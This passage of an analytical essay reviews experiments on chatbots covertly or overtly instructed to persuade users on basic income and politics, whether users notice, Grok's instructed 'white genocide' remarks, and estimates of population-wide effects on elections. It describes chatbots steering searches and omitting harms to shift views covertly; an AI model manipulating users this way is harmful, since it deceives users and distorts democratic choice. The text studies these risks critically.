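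Hiding the chatbot's aim therefore doesn't prevent persuasion when people spend a conversation on the topic. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of having them discuss it, because the chatbot's instruction was also much more forceful than the UBI chatbot's. It could make its whole case, leave out harms unless the user mentioned them, and steer web searches towards favourable studies, while the UBI chatbot had a sentence or two. The researchers also hadn't registered the social media test in advance, and they compared the one-sided chatbot with a balanced one rather than with one that had no instruction on the subject.

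### What users noticed and what it could cost a company

Even this restrained persuasion affected how people saw the chatbot. Compared with the control group, the covert group agreed more strongly that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). After correction for the number of questions tested, all four differences had a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Measured in standard deviations, the instruction's negative effect on opinions of the chatbot was about three times as large as its effect on views on UBI.

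However, their behaviour hardly changed. The covert group sent an average of 4 fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, a difference that could have been due to chance, and trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did. But the researchers were paying everyone to keep using it, so the experiment was little help in estimating how many customers would leave.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company could make its chatbot more persuasive by raising a subject more often or arguing harder, but that more users would then notice. People rated the overt UBI chat 1.55 SD higher on "trying to persuade me" than the control group rated its chat about autumn.

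More forceful replies may also be less pleasant to read. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations, generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction, and scored both replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those in which the overt reply mentioned UBI. This evidence is indirect because no users compared the replies.

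People may also punish whoever is behind the chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people who saw only an AI label did, and they supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

These consequences arise only if people notice. Grok's "white genocide" remarks in May 2025 were easy to notice. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok added that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". By contrast, DeepSeek did not reveal its instructions when the UBI researchers tested it.

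The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best counterexample to the trade-off. Their subtle chatbot steered people towards sponsored books, but few of its users reported any bias. Customers who ask for a book have already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to mention it, and they may have no earlier opinion to defend. Fear of detection may therefore restrain a company less in shopping than in politics.

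### What the researchers had planned

The researchers registered their plan on 6 August, two days after assigning people to groups and before collecting any outcome data. It covered the covert effect, the overt effect, the direct comparison between them, the complier effect and the test of predicted openings. In September, before the final survey opened, they added the questions about how people saw the chatbot, and they treat those results as exploratory.

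The researchers had not planned to present the results as a hypothetical vote, so the contrast between 1 and 21 percentage points depends on a choice they made later. They counted neutral answers as votes against the payments, and another rule could have given somewhat different figures. They also had not planned the comparisons of message length, recent openings, the two sides of the argument and the replayed replies. The main result is therefore better supported than most of the explanations for it.

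The researchers also changed how they predicted openings, replaying only the first four turns of each conversation. The plan required them to check these predictions before exporting any outcome data, but they ran the check about 11 hours after the final survey opened and after seeing preliminary results. The check used only conversation logs, so survey answers could not have affected the calculation itself. The mid-study changes to the home page and news digest were the same in every group, so they don't bias the comparison, but they gave the covert chatbot more chances to argue.

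### Limits in both directions

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The topic was favourable, the home page steered people towards it, and the payments kept them talking. The sample was also unusual, but it is less clear whether this made persuasion easier or harder. About 52% of participants were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of voters in the three states, and participants were more likely to have voted in recent elections. Politically engaged people may give a chatbot more opportunities to persuade them but also resist its arguments more.

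Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion harder. A determined company could allow its chatbot more than two sentences, train it specifically to persuade, or have it draw on slanted sources. People have also used commercial chatbots for years, and may trust them more than one they have used for a month. In this experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the chatbot at the start and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

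Participants also knew they were in a study, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. Warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect in other experiments. The overt group had read the same form, so the form can explain the gap between the two effects only if it protected people better against passing remarks than against open argument. The weekly UBI question could also have made people suspicious or encouraged them to repeat their earlier answers.

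The experiment tested one instruction on one policy. A company might prefer a chatbot that leans slightly left or right on hundreds of subjects, so that it could try to persuade users in most conversations about public affairs. Velez and colleagues reply that this would give auditors more chances to detect the slant. A useful next experiment would assign people to chatbots instructed to persuade with different degrees of force, from a passing remark to a full argument, and pay them for completing surveys but not for using the chatbot. Researchers could then measure how much persuasion each level adds and how many users it drives away.

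## Estimating the effect on a whole population

To estimate the effect on a whole population, researchers multiply the number of people an influence reaches by its average effect on each person. They use this method because they can't keep a random half of a country away from AI and compare its beliefs with those of the other half. They developed the method on content unrelated to AI.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

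Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much Facebook links reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links and combined the predictions with the number of times Facebook's 233 million US users had seen each one. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

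average effect per user = sum of (views of each link × its effect per view) ÷ number of users

Posts with false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points among people who saw them, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper. Other links were accurate but alarming, such as a story about a healthy person who died after vaccination. Misleading content that fact-checkers had not flagged was less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but many more people saw it, so its total effect was 46 times as large (MIT Sloan, 2024).

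Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* estimates that the unflagged content had an effect of about 2.3 percentage points across all users. That is 46 times the effect of the flagged posts, which works out to about 0.05 points. At 1.5 points per view, this corresponds to only one view of a flagged post for every 30 users. Measuring persuasiveness alone would have wrongly identified the flagged posts as having the larger effect.

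Allen roughly estimates that the content dissuaded about 3 million people from getting vaccinated. This is lower than 5.4 million, which is 2.3% of 233 million, presumably because Allen allowed for people whose actions don't match their stated intentions.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the estimate as a lower bound because the study covers only links. That would be true if the effects per view were right, but people probably read a headline more carefully in an experiment than in a feed. The simple formula also gives the tenth alarming story a person sees the same weight as the first.

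### The cost of a persuaded voter

Facebook puts links in front of people, whereas somebody has to start a conversation with a chatbot. In their 2025 framework for assessing persuasion risks, which draws on survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues treated this as a cost:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

In the researchers' first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later, and they used this figure for both the chatbot and the video.

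Chen and colleagues then lowered their estimate of the video's effect, because participants had to watch it and pay attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, each persuaded voter costs $100.

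For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it and assumed that the full 5 points would survive.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta, $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

(The journal version gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.)

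The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers discounted only the video. If the video kept 14% of its effect, as the median expert expected, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The video would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot option if it kept more than about 2% of its effect, even if the chatbot kept all of its own.

Chen and colleagues chose 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. These are good reasons for caution about the chatbot as well as the video. People on Prolific also engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta did, so 5 points is probably too high for the Meta advertisements.

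Other inputs matter nearly as much. Using Google's own price range for these advertisements, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, would cut the video's cost from $100 to between $5 and $16. The $53 figure includes everyone who sent the chatbot at least one message. Including only those who sent two raises it to about $73.

Newer models should make chatbot persuasion cheaper. Chen and colleagues compared frontier models and found that chatbots raised support for the immigration policy about 1.5 times as much as a campaign advertisement did. If that advantage lasted a month, the $48 cost would fall to about $32.

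A low price helps little if few people can be reached at that price. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the rewarded Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them with the 1% discount, or 294,000 with the 14% discount.

These costs apply to a campaign that has to buy people's attention. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has that attention, and its main downside to persuading users is the risk that they notice.

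### Where the figure of 73 in 8,000 comes from

In the rewarded Meta campaign that Chen and colleagues ran, only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI, even for a dollar. This finding has been widely repeated. For example, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article, repeats it from a news feature in *Science*.

Meta displayed the advertisement to 8,253 users, many of whom may have scrolled past it. Of these, 102 (1.2%) sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 (0.9%) sent at least two. These percentages are response rates to an advertisement, and "agreed" is a misleading word for them because nobody asked the users individually. The rates don't show that the other 99% would refuse to talk about politics with a chatbot they already use. A political campaign might get an even lower rate, since a university ran these advertisements and people respond more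 readily to universities.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company told its chatbot to support one side in an election. In AISI's survey, 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, one overt conversation shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. If every one of the 13% had such a conversation and moved as much, the total would be:

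0.13 × 21 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

If only one in ten of their conversations were persuasive, and each person had one, the total would be 0.27 points.

Neither number is a forecast, because the "one in ten" is invented and the other inputs measure different outcomes, in different countries, with different kinds of chatbot. The 13% comes from a British survey in 2024 about ordinary commercial chatbots, which had not been told to persuade anyone. The 21 points come from Americans in 2026, who answered minutes after a purpose-built chatbot had argued with them about a policy on which many people have no firm view.

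The 21 points also combine shifts in opposite directions, because the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. A company supporting one side would have many conversations with people who already agreed with it and whose votes it couldn't gain. The table changes one assumption at a time, except where noted.

| Assumption | Total effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One in ten conversations persuasive | 0.27 |
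| Half of the people reached already agree | 0.14 |
| Only 40% of the effect lasts until the vote | 0.11 |
| Half already agree, and only 40% lasts | 0.05 |
| 40% of voters reached instead of 13% | 0.84 |

The covert part of the same experiment gives another estimate. Dividing the 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote by the 51-point difference in the share of people reached implies an effect of about 2 points among those reached. If a covert chatbot reached 13% of voters, the total shift would be about 0.25 points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, so zero is also a reasonable estimate.

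For a presidential race, the effect per conversation would probably be much smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale. Multiplying by 0.13 gives 0.5 points on that scale, but a shift in preference doesn't usually change a vote, since most people who move from 10 to 14 still vote for the same candidate.

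### What the calculation leaves out

How much a persuasive effect **fades** depends on timing and on the outcome measured. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, about 38% of the initial rise in the share of people supporting the policy remained after a month, compared with 57% of the rise in an index of three questions. A persuader could avoid much of the loss by waiting until the last days before a vote, though many people would have voted or made up their minds by then.

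A rival campaign could reduce the effect further by making its own case to the same voters, though it couldn't rebut a covert argument as precisely as the second chatbot did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

The calculation also leaves out what people would have seen without the chatbot. Control groups in the survey experiments chatted about autumn or watched an unrelated video, but in an election, someone who didn't ask a chatbot might have seen a campaign advertisement. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, chatbots moved opinion on immigration by 6.8 points more than the advertisement did. If a chatbot reached 13% of the population and replaced an advertisement for the same side, the gain would be only that difference, or 0.9 points across the population. If it replaced an advertisement for the other side, the gain would be larger than calculated.

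People can pass on the arguments they hear. If each persuaded person persuades r others on average, and those people do the same, the total effect is the direct effect divided by 1 − r. If r is 0.1, the direct effect of 0.27 points becomes a total of 0.30, and if r is 0.5, the total is about 0.55. Nobody has measured r for AI conversations. r probably depends on the message, as the mock social media posts in the conspiracy experiments suggest.

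Self-selection could make the estimate too high or too low. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only about 0.7% of conversations during the treatment were about the midterm elections. The people who start such conversations may be engaged voters with firm views, or voters who have no opinion yet and want help with a low-profile contest. The average effect among paid participants doesn't describe either group well.

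Finally, many AI systems might lean the same way, which would make their combined effect larger. For example, ten equally popular chatbots might each move their users 2 points to the left or right. If each chatbot's direction is random, most of the effects cancel, and the average across all users typically shifts by about 0.6 points. If all ten lean left, the average shifts by 2 points. Companies that train on similar text and copy each other's methods could produce a shared lean without planning it.

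Opposing campaigns might not cancel out. In the second of their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that all four models moved people further towards the liberal position than the conservative one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 26.2 points in the liberal direction and 11.8 in the conservative direction. Grok 4 moved it by 16.9 and 7.9 points respectively. If each side's chatbot reached 6.5% of voters, all of whom opposed its position, the average gap between the two directions would produce a net liberal shift of 0.7 points.

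However, the chatbots argued against each participant's own view, so chatbots arguing opposite sides spoke to different people. Conservatives on Prolific may be easier to persuade, or the difference may be specific to immigration and the minimum wage.

### Advertising and campaign contact

Velez and colleagues say their covert effect is comparable to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured the advertising effect in 59 randomised experiments and also found it small. By this comparison, one overt conversation has about ten times the effect of an advertisement.

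This comparison overstates the advantage of conversation, because opinions of a well-known candidate are harder to change than opinions of an unfamiliar policy, as the election experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest. When Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on the same issue, chatbots had an advantage of about 1.5 to 2.3 times rather than ten.

The benchmark is even lower outside surveys. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections and found minimal persuasive effects. If advertisements that move opinion by more than 10 points in a survey have almost no effect in a general election, something twice as persuasive could also do very little. Voters in these elections have usually chosen a side already and hear from both campaigns, and a chatbot would face the same obstacles.

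Chatbots might persuade people more than canvassers do because people choose to ask chatbots for help, such as when a voter wants to know what a ballot measure would do, whereas canvassers usually arrive uninvited. Field experiments on canvassing can't show how much difference this makes.

### The missing real-world effects

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, the effects should be visible by now. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign had chatbots text voters, and only 1.7% replied. The first five influence operations that OpenAI reported all scored 2 or lower on the six-point Breakout Scale.

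The reply rate is the most informative of these facts because it measures reach directly. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, support among the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. That share is surprisingly large, but it amounts to at most about 3 in every 1,000 people targeted.

The election result is much weaker evidence. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and an advertisement with AI-generated pictures is not a conversation with an AI. The effect also might not appear as a polling error, since a voter persuaded in September would already be counted on the Republican side in an October poll. A four-point error would also hide an effect of 0.27 points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect that small on an evenly divided vote, a randomised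 experiment would need about 1.1 million people, or perhaps 400,000 with a good measure of their earlier views.

The absence of visible effects is therefore good evidence against mass persuasion on the scale that survey experiments might suggest, but not against effects of a fraction of a point. It also provides little evidence about covert influence by a chatbot's owner, which would leave no advertising budget or fake accounts to detect. Tadepalli also excludes some other routes to influence, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

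Researchers disagree about how to weigh experimental evidence against real-world evidence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) trusts the overall impression of weak real-world effects more than the experiments, and places AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional persuader. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers limit the tactics they allow. The accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit invented personal histories, as a real manipulator might.

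Simon considers persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Attention should become less of an obstacle as more people bring political questions to chatbots themselves, but settled views will still be one. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the *Science* feature, the sociologist Robb Willer suspects that persuadability itself has a limit, and thinks people are already closer to the maximum than the minimum.

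Velez and colleagues doubt that covert chatbots can persuade on the scale many people fear, but they point out that effects of the size they found could decide a close election. If 0.27% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.54 percentage points. That would change the winner in about five of 1,000 two-candidate races with margins spread evenly between a 50-point loss and a 50-point win. Anything else that moved as many voters, such as advertisements or bad weather, would have the same effect. A chatbot differs because one company could change its instructions in all 1,000 races at once, without needing to know beforehand which five would be close.

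The number of people reached is also growing. In the US, 21% of adults told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Using that figure instead of the 13% from Britain raises the illustrative total from 0.27 to 0.44 points, assuming that the new users are as easy to persuade as the old ones and that one in ten of their conversations is persuasive.
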